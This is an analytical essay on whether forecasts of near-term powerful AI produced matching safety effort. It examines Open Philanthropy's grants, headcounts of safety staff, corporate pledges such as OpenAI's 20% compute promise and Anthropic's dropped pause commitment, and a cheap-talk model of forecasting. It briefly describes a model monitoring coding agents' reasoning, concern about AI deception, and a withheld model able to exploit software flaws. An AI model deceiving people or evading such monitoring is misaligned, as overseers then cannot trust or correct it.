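Open Philanthropy records multi-year grants in the year it awards them, so its annual totals fluctuate. Each row below except the last shows a single large grant.

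| Year | Forecast | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | $1.2 million towards the Future of Life Institute's research grants |
| 2016 | Karnofsky: more than 10% before 2036 | $5.6 million for a new centre at Berkeley; $500,000 for MIRI |
| 2017 | | $30 million for OpenAI; $3.75 million for MIRI |
| 2019 | | $55 million for a new policy centre at Georgetown University |
| 2020 | Cotra: median of about 2050 | |
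| 2021 | Karnofsky: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 | $9.4 million for Redwood Research |
| 2024 | | About $50 million in total |

The grants rose sharply between 2016 and 2019, though the published forecasts did not get shorter. Their size seems to have depended more on whether Open Philanthropy could find an organisation able to use a large sum, or help start one, as it did at Berkeley and Georgetown, than on the forecasts.

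The last row comes from the wiki page *Holden Karnofsky*, which also puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2014 at $336 million out of more than $4 billion. If those figures are roughly right, the funder most associated with AI risk spent about 8% of its money on AI safety. That is a lot for a cause that almost nobody else would fund, but it suggests that forecasts of imminent AI had not taken over the organisation.

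The grant to OpenAI is the hardest to classify. It came with a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, and Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. But the money was for general support, so it also paid for capabilities research. Critics say the grant sped up OpenAI, which would otherwise have had to raise the money on worse terms. Karnofsky replies that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and never crucial, though he accepts that running such a laboratory poses big risks to the world.

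Karnofsky's comparison is not very reassuring, because OpenAI raised most of its money later. In 2017 it was a small nonprofit, and $30 million was a lot of money for it. He also discloses a conflict of interest: his wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and owns equity in both. One of the advertised questions for his Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, was whether he regretted the grant.

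If all of the $30 million counts as safety effort, it makes up about 9% of the $336 million. Strictly speaking, some of it probably should not count.

### Did long timelines control the money?

Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, especially at Oxford, had put AGI about thirty years away and the chance of "utter AI ruin" below 10%, and that these beliefs had decided who got money. As evidence of the beliefs, he pointed to Cotra's report and to one by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. For the claim about funding, he relied mainly on his memory of Open Philanthropy staff telling him that these reports represented the worldview on which MIRI's funding would depend.

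He wanted to know whether anyone with shorter timelines and a higher estimate of ruin had controlled substantial money, or Open Philanthropy's public reputation, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The funder's willingness to let staff disagree would not change his mind. He compared it to an expensively dressed man on a sinking ship who tells the other passengers that there is a 10% chance of the ship going down within a week, which sounds concerned but still keeps them away from the lifeboats.

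Several people thought Yudkowsky was partly right about the beliefs. A researcher who had worked at the Berkeley centre while Open Philanthropy funded it agreed that thirty years and 10% fairly summarised what the organisation believed around 2020. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the Oxford group, thought Yudkowsky overstated the difference between their views and his but was right about its direction. The charge against Oxford is weaker, because Toby Ord reported that eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute gave a median of 2034 in a private exercise in 2017.

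The second part of the charge met much more resistance. In his reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shlegeris wrote that, as far as he could tell, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines under thirty years and a risk above 10%. Many staff believed in such timelines and risks, while others thought both unlikely but expected their money to do more good if they proved true.

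Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will arrive within ten years. Grant A would do 10 units of good, but only if AI arrives in that time. Grant B would do 2 units of good, but only if AI takes longer.

Grant A: 0.2 × 10 = 2 units

Grant B: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units

The funder should choose Grant A, even though it thinks A will probably achieve nothing. So a median of 2050 doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2050.

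Karnofsky wrote that a 10% to 50% chance of powerful AI by 2036 had seemed high enough to justify urgent action, and that between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it were ten, five or three years away. He also thinks that following the people who expected it soonest would often have led to worse decisions. As he remembers it, those people wanted more money for technical research and less for policy.

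But these replies explain which grants Open Philanthropy chose better than they explain how much it spent. If the funder in the example raises its probability from 20% to 60%, Grant A is worth 6 units instead of 2, and many projects the funder used to reject become worth funding. A funder that expected AGI by 2035 should probably have spent more than one that gave it a 10% chance, even if both preferred the same kinds of project.

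Karnofsky opposed trying to maximise the amount of money Open Philanthropy gave away, and still doesn't wish it had done so, even if AGI is a year away. If good projects were scarce, a shorter timeline would not have immediately produced more of them. But it might have led Open Philanthropy to start more organisations, since it had already shown that it could.

Yudkowsky also argued that money can distort research without anyone intending it. Researchers know who pays them, and a funder that thinks catastrophe unlikely will attract people who agree. The Berkeley researcher remembered Open Philanthropy trying hard to avoid this. To his frustration, one of its staff refused to tell him what they believed about some question, because they didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. The refusal is some evidence of good intentions, but this approach can't have worked very well once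 the organisation was publishing long reports on its staff's views.

Yudkowsky's argument about forecasting was weaker. He suggested that superforecasters had told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, and cited a forecast that AI had a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the tournament he apparently meant, the superforecasters put the chance at 5% or more, and Open Philanthropy has said it did not specifically fund that tournament. The superforecasters were also much more sceptical about AI than Open Philanthropy. In 2022 they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted in 2020 that runs would reach $1 billion by 2025. Yudkowsky accepted that this counted somewhat against him.

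His complaint about Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest is harder to dismiss. He said all the prize money for challenging its views on AI went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. When the organisation announced the results, it had written that an essay can be useful without being wholly persuasive and that other judges might reasonably have picked different winners, but neither point explains why the winners would all lean the same way.

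Reputation may have mattered more than timelines to MIRI's funding. One respondent recalled that Open Philanthropy's published explanation of its 2016 grant to MIRI gave a range of $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that the funder chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same respondent had heard a story that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared association with MIRI would damage its own credibility. Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded more, so if these accounts are right, concern about reputation helped keep the grant smaller.

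All the main participants have a stake in the dispute. Yudkowsky's institute wanted more money than it got, Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, and Shlegeris runs a laboratory that Open Philanthropy has funded. No one sorted the grants by the timelines they were aimed at, so "most" is Shlegeris's impression. Muehlhauser adds in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Open Philanthropy has no single institutional view, and that his own view has been close to Yudkowsky's since 2010. Yudkowsky is broadly right about the published forecasts, but the 2016 passage is good evidence that Open Philanthropy acted because AI might come early. He has produced no equally strong evidence that the long median forecasts determined its grants.

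### How many people work on safety

By the most detailed headcount, the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from 300 to 600, and the number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used staff pages, LinkedIn and publications to estimate how many people at each worked on safety.

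Readers who worked at some of these places soon found mistakes. The Berkeley centre is listed with 10 technical FTEs, but one of its researchers counted about 18. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25, though somebody there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Many Chinese groups are missing, and one organisation is listed twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. Safety teams inside the AI companies are especially hard to count from outside.

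The growth is also less certain than the two totals make it look. The 2025 count includes organisations that existed in 2022 but that the earlier count missed. For earlier years, the compiler assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which gave about 50 technical researchers in 2015. Someone who was around at the time remembered at most 30. If that is right, the technical field grew about twentyfold in ten years, with most of the growth after 2020.

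Karnofsky's forecast was public in 2016, but safety work grew slowly for several years afterward, which suggests that a forecast alone was not enough. Many people probably needed to see both funding and visible progress in AI before they could treat the forecast as a reason to change jobs.

### Government money and AI investment

Governments began funding AI safety late, but with larger budgets. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. This was more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2024, although Britain did not spend it all in one year. The United States gave its institute only $10 million in 2024. In the 2025 headcount, the British institute had about 75 full-time-equivalent staff working on safety and governance, compared with 50 at the European Union's AI Office and 10 at its American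 counterpart.

No complete total exists for private giving in 2025 or 2026. The clearest figure for 2025 is the $60 million or more that Longview directed. If Open Philanthropy's $336 million is about 60% of all outside funding for AI safety, according to the wiki page, funders outside the AI companies have given about $560 million since 2014.

Spending on AI itself is far larger. Matthews puts investment in AI infrastructure at $650 billion to $700 billion for 2026, well above the $520 billion that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher known for very aggressive forecasts, projected in 2024. At that rate, the industry spends $560 million every seven or eight hours.

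The two sums aren't quite comparable, because data centres also run safety experiments and serve ordinary customers, and the $560 million excludes spending by governments and on the companies' own safety teams. But even ten times as much safety money, given over more than a decade, would be less than 1% of what the industry is spending on infrastructure in 2026.

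## AI companies: forecasts, promises and resources

The totals for outside funding leave out the companies that build the most capable models. Leaders of these companies have given some of the shortest timelines on record for powerful AI, and most have also said it could be catastrophic. The companies have far more staff and computing power than any charity. Belief in imminent AI should therefore be most likely to lead to safety work at these companies.

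### DeepMind

Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, though he said careful preparation might avert disaster. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In a June 2011 interview for the website Less Wrong, Legg gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his number one risk for the century, ahead of engineered pathogens. Asked how likely people were to go extinct within a year of human-level AI, he answered maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

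Legg had a date and a danger in mind in 2011, but he also thought it was hard to make a machine safe before anyone understood how it would work. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, though Google never named its members. DeepMind's technical safety team seems to have formed only around 2016, when about five of the seventeen years between the interview and Legg's median date had passed. The team was small. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a November 2017 paper that tested learning programs for unsafe behaviour in simple grid-shaped environments, had eight authors, including Legg.

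Legg has hardly moved that date in fifteen years. In November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is not identical to his earlier definition. Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. In 2025 he had said that it was only a "handful of years away" and that he was very worried about AI systems deceiving people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades the leading companies on safety.

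The 2025 headcount of the safety field counts 30 technical safety researchers at DeepMind and 10 people working on governance. One reader was surprised that the technical figure was so low, and the compiler said it was a guess based on the company's research agendas and publications. Even several times that number would be a small part of a company with thousands of staff.

Legg and Hassabis also don't have final control over resources, because Google owns DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a Paris summit in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out." The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a model's release without senior executives' agreement. A frightened forecaster who doesn't control the budget may produce less safety work than his beliefs would suggest.

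### OpenAI and the Superalignment team

Sam Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential. Since then he has predicted nearer dates and softened his tone. In September 2024 he thought superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. He then wrote that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable", and in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

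OpenAI made its most specific promise about safety in July 2023. It said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that nobody had a way to control such a system. It started a team called Superalignment to solve the problem in four years, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher. OpenAI pledged that, over those four years, it would devote to the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then.

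The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, drew on six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI revised the team's computing budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team's requests down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the sources said that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

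The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper about using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at the company, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had begun before then. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman,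 OpenAI's president, thanked him and said the company would concentrate on testing the models it was developing.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, and some may have lost the argument over chips. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

### What the 20% meant

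Later in 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators in a letter that the 20% pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company over several years, "not just a specific team". It said it was still keeping the promise.

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's reading, because the company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute and called Superalignment only its "chief basic research bet". But it dedicated the computing power to aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than AI safety in general. A filter that stops a current chatbot from giving weapons advice is safety work, but it does little to control a machine cleverer than its makers. OpenAI's reading also doesn't explain why executives refused extra chips to the team they had presented as their main bet.

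The size of the pledge was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate it. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or just 1–2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly when a company is growing. Suppose by July 2023 OpenAI had secured chips that supply 100 units of computing a year, and its total then doubled every year.

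| Year of the pledge | Total computing | 20% of the original chips each year | 5% of the original chips each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Second | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| Third | 400 | 20 | 5 |
| Fourth | 800 | 20 | 5 |
| Four years together | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could keep its promise to the letter with less than 2% of its computing, though many people took "20%" to mean that a fifth would go to safety. OpenAI sometimes added to the confusion. A page of its safety standards, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards*, describes the promise as 20% of "our compute", which would be 300 of the 1,500 units, and mentions no date.

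The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in April 2026. According to a summary of it, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, often on its oldest hardware. In the example's first year that would be one or two units, well below both columns. This fits the pledge only if most of the computing was left to the fourth year, and OpenAI closed the team before the first year was over. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has not broken the pledge, but it does not appear to have published figures that would let outsiders check.

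Even this small share may have been worth a lot of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion. One percent of that is $50 million, about what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. Superalignment existed for less than half of 2024 and often used old chips, so its computing cost less than that. Still, a frontier lab can disappoint its safety researchers while giving them resources that few charities could match.

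The wider safety staff at OpenAI shrank too, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had worked on governance there. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of future AGI and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

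### Anthropic and the promise to pause

OpenAI had made an even more demanding promise in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI before it did. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, helped write the charter. The next year, as OpenAI was closing an investment deal with Microsoft, he found that the terms would let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled in the New Yorker article, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei says Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, which Altman says he doesn't remember.

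Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic. Its forecast timelines are among the shortest of any company's. In an October 2024 essay Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, and described them as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

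In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safety measures to what its models could do. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold a model back if the models' abilities got ahead of the measures, and it did so without waiting for its competitors to make the same promise.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in the third version of the policy. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

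This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could just as easily have made it in 2023, when it already had larger and richer rivals. One change by 2026 was that Anthropic might soon have to keep its promise. In 2023 a pause was a remote possibility, and Anthropic gave up almost nothing by promising one. By early 2026 models were approaching the ability levels at which the policy required much stronger protections. The original pledge is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up than it seemed at the time.

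The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors might do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the same findings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis have since said they would support a slowdown only if their rivals slowed down too.

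The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely, so it isn't a neutral judge. Its grades depend on the opinions of seven reviewers, several of whom have warned publicly about AI. The changes to the pledges are easier to verify, because the companies publish their frameworks and anyone can compare versions.

Anthropic has also held back a product. In 2026 it judged its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, too dangerous for general release, and it did not sell a safeguarded successor to the public until June. Holding Mythos back probably cost Anthropic revenue, so it is better evidence of concern than a promise would be. But Anthropic only restricted who could use the model, and it kept developing new ones. The danger was also immediate, because criminals could use Mythos to break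 into computers. A company can take that risk seriously because it fears lawsuits or government action, whatever it thinks about superintelligence.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and gave $10 million for safety research the next year. He founded xAI in 2023. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and that same year he put the chance of AI going badly at 10% to 20%. In November 2025 he said that in the long term AI would be in charge, "not humans".

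Musk's beliefs about AI have produced very little safety work at his own company, xAI. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F overall and found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" there. The institute may have missed people, since xAI did not answer that year's survey, and an earlier report of two or three safety staff is also second-hand. But outsiders would probably have noticed a large team, because it would want to hire and publish. Musk believed the forecast, saw the danger and had already paid for useful safety work in 2015, so it is hard to explain the lack of safety work at xAI by doubt about AI.

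Meta's leaders also expected powerful AI, but saw less to fear. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". A year earlier he had described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said he worried more about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company getting very strong AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence "complete B.S." The 2025 headcount lists five people in Meta's alignment and safety group for superintelligence, which is tiny for such a rich company but roughly what one would expect from people who thought the danger was remote.

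Meta has since become more active on AI safety. It rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking between December 2025 and July 2026, after publishing a fuller safety framework. It also named a team working on preparedness, alignment and attacks on its own models.

### Counting the safety staff

The companies could settle much of this by publishing staff numbers. The Future of Life Institute asks each company to list its technical safety teams and the number of full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers on each team. It also asks companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to distinguish work on the safety of current products from research on future systems.

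None of the largest companies has given a usable figure for how many people work on safety. Only OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, returned the Future of Life Institute's survey in July 2025, according to *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025). In the next two rounds, OpenAI listed its safety projects and Anthropic named several teams, but neither gave a number. Google DeepMind didn't give one either, nor did Meta in 2026. Z.ai, which is much smaller, reported 20 to 30 people in December 2025 and "10+" in 2026. The fall may only reflect a change in which teams it counted, because the earlier answer covered a team that trains models after their initial training and the later one covered only its safety centre.

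In March 2026, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called her count "a rough estimate" (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson 2026). According to a short summary of the column, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. The summary also says that the column doesn't explain how Olson counted or which jobs qualified as safety.

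| Company | 2025 headcount of the field | Figure in Mentat's summary, 2026 | Number given to the Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 technical, 10 governance | About 200 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical, 10 governance | No separate figure | None |
| Anthropic | 40 technical | No separate figure | None |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 | Did not respond |
| Meta | 5 technical | Outside the count | None |

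The two figures for OpenAI's safety staff differ by a factor of eight. OpenAI was hiring quickly, but its safety staff is unlikely to have grown that much in about six months. The 2025 headcount was meant to include only people whose main job was advancing AI safety research or policy. Olson's figure probably also includes many who test current products or stop people from misusing them. Their work is useful too, but only the research and policy staff are mainly preparing for the powerful AI in the forecasts.

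The denominator matters as much as the numerator, because the 11,000 people include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters. If only a third of them did technical work, safety staff would make up about 10% of that group. This figure would better show how companies use their scientific talent, but nobody outside the companies knows how many technical staff they have.

The share of OpenAI's staff working on safety does not seem to have risen much. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023, so the roughly 30 people Kokotajlo counted would have been about 4% of the staff. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, and 200 safety staff would again be about 4%, even though this later count probably uses a broader definition. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 employees by the end of the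 year. To keep the share constant, it would have had to hire about 155 more safety staff in nine months.

### Sorting the publications

Research output is another measure of effort. In January 2026 Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded to one, and fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's output over time.

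Anthropic's share had fallen steadily, OpenAI's had risen, and DeepMind's had risen slightly from a low level. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank the two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, equally.

The trend at Anthropic is the least certain of these findings, because the tally missed the safety posts on Anthropic's separate site. As more safety work moved there, safety posts would make up a smaller share of the main blog even if Anthropic was doing more safety work overall. Finke also suggested that the people building Anthropic's products may have started to publish more.

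DeepMind's low share of safety papers is misleading for a different reason. It publishes a lot of research in biology, mathematics and other sciences, which it can release without helping its competitors. These papers lower the safety share, though few of the scientists who wrote them could have worked on controlling language models instead. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less research of this kind.

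All three companies also keep most of their best capabilities research secret. If a lab had 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects and published eight of each, safety would make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. A high share of safety publications is therefore weak evidence of how a company divides its effort. Changes in that share over time would be somewhat better evidence if the companies' publication habits had stayed the same, but they have changed.

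Titles also give little information for sorting publications, and rounding the probabilities loses some of it. If the language model gives each of ten titles a 45% chance of being about safety, none are counted as safety papers, although the probabilities imply that four or five are. The biggest flaw, which Finke himself pointed out, is that a blog post on a company's front page and an ordinary conference paper each count once. He suggested that a better version would use preprints.

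### Why safety spending is hard to separate

Part of the difficulty is that companies rarely disclose how they use their computing power, as Denain and Wu found when they tried to work out what share goes to final training runs, which produce the models that companies release. The figure was about 10% for OpenAI in 2024. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, revealed their total research computing when they went public in January 2026, and final runs took up 23% and 12% of it respectively. None of these figures separates out safety work. Safety experiments would be counted in the remainder, along with thousands of other tests.

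Even full disclosure of spending would not cleanly separate safety from product development, because the same work often serves both. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, Leike and Amodei, published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compared pairs of short video clips, and the system learned to do more of what they preferred. The researchers' motive was largely safety, since it is hard to write down exactly what a machine should do. Five years later a version of the method turned a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answered questions and became one of the fastest-growing products in history. A company could reasonably count the original research as safety spending and the later use of the same technique as product development.

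Delaying a release has the same problem. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023, and said that it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. That work also made the model easier to sell, because customers were more willing to pay for one that followed instructions and made fewer things up. The six months were therefore partly a sacrifice and partly ordinary product development, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI could say how much of the time was each.

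More recently, OpenAI has begun using one of its strongest models to monitor the AI agents that write code inside the company. The monitor reads the agents' reasoning and reports actions that may go against a user's intentions. It is a real safety measure, and running a frontier model on every conversation must take a lot of computing power. But OpenAI would need some kind of supervision anyway before it could trust agents with its own software, so the monitor also speeds up capabilities research.

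One way to estimate a company's true safety effort is to exclude the work it would still pay for if it cared only about profit over the next two years. It would still pay for training the chatbot to behave well and for much of the monitoring. It would probably not pay for a proof that a training method stays safe in machines far more capable than today's. By this standard, the true safety effort is smaller than the companies claim, though no outsider can say by how much.

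The companies object that narrow counts leave out too much. OpenAI told the senators that safety work happened across the company. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic stressed its "origin as a safety research lab" and pointed to teams that study alignment, examine the inner workings of models, test models by attacking them, and build safeguards. A count of researchers with "alignment" in their job titles would miss many of these people, as well as the engineers who build tools for them.

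OpenAI's figures also exclude its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. If half of that $1 billion went to resilience, the amount would nearly equal the roughly $560 million that outside funders have given to AI safety since 2014. But the foundation has not said how it will divide the money, and resilience includes industry standards for young people's use of AI as well as independent testing and basic safety research.

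## Whether the forecasts were firm beliefs

A chief executive who says that powerful AI is a few years away makes their company more attractive to investors and recruits. Long before AI companies existed, a bold forecast could help the head of a university laboratory win a grant. If people made these forecasts only for these benefits, they had no belief to act on, and the shortage of safety work needs no further explanation.

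### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender makes a statement, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. How much the receiver can learn from the statement depends on how closely their interests match.

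Suppose the head of an AI laboratory asks for a large grant to build a human-level machine. The funder wants to pay only if such a machine is near, and initially puts the chance at 30%. The head knows whether it is near. In each cell below, the first number is the head's gain and the second is the funder's.

| What the head knows | Large grant | No grant |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines are near | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
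| Human-level machines are far off | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The head gains 2 from the grant whether or not a breakthrough is near, and so says "near" in both cases. The funder learns nothing and still puts the probability that one is near at 30%. At that probability the grant is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.5 to the funder, who refuses it. Even a head who really is close to a breakthrough therefore gets no money. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that no information can pass in a game like this, because the sender always wants the receiver to do the same thing.

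Suppose that a head who takes the money and doesn't deliver loses 3 in reputation. If the machines are far off, the head's gain from the grant falls from 2 to −1, so only a head who expects success will ask for it, and the funder can believe the claim. But the head loses reputation only if somebody remembers the forecast. If the chance of that is q, overclaiming gains the head 2 − 3q on average, which is negative only when q is above two thirds. A two-year forecast might be that likely to be remembered, but a twenty-year forecast probably won't be, because the head may have retired by then.

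Many forecasters are somewhere in between, and would like listeners to expect AI a little sooner than they do themselves. Sobel and Crawford showed that talk can then carry some information, but only in broad categories. Suppose the head's honest estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 years, and the head would always like the funder to believe a date four years earlier. An exact number would soon become meaningless, because the head would subtract four years, the funder would learn to add four, the head would then subtract eight, and so on.

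Two vague statements can still be credible, however. The funder takes "within 28 years" to mean about 14 years and "later than that" to mean about 34. A head who expects 30 years would like the funder to believe 26. The truthful statement leaves the funder's belief 8 years away from 26 and the exaggeration leaves it 12 years away, so the head tells the truth. If the head wanted to shift the funder's belief by ten years or more, even these vague statements would stop being credible.

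Minsky's 1967 forecast, unlike the disputed one in *Life*, gave the timescale only as "a generation". Under this model, that is about as precise as a speaker with a stake in what listeners believe can be, but a speaker who was honestly uncertain would be just as vague.

A reader can discount a forecast without calling it a lie. In the grant example, the honest head and the dishonest one use the same words. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example with the same structure, about a job applicant, and also observes that people don't seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should.

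### Insincere, unexamined or uncertain

Someone whose forecast changed nothing about their work may have been insincere. They may instead have believed the forecast without thinking it through, much as people know they will die and still don't write a will. Or they may have thought hard about it and remained very unsure.

These cases should produce different evidence. An insincere forecaster will say one thing in public and another in private. Someone who has never thought the forecast through will answer honestly, but the answer will depend a lot on the wording of the question. Someone who has thought about it and is still unsure will give a wide range that stays roughly the same however the question is worded.

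Wide uncertainty is a poor reason to do nothing. Karnofsky's 10% estimate was enough to change Open Philanthropy's priorities. People who haven't thought their forecast through are much more likely to do nothing, because hardly anyone changes career because of an estimate they made on the spot.

### Survey answers that depend on the question

The researchers who answered the 2023 survey had no grants that depended on their answers, so they had little reason to be insincere. But the dates they forecast were very unstable.

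Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation. The full automation of labour should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the survey's 50% date for all occupations was 2116, 69 years after its date for all tasks. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and write that they don't know why.

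They do suggest some possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that occupation may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

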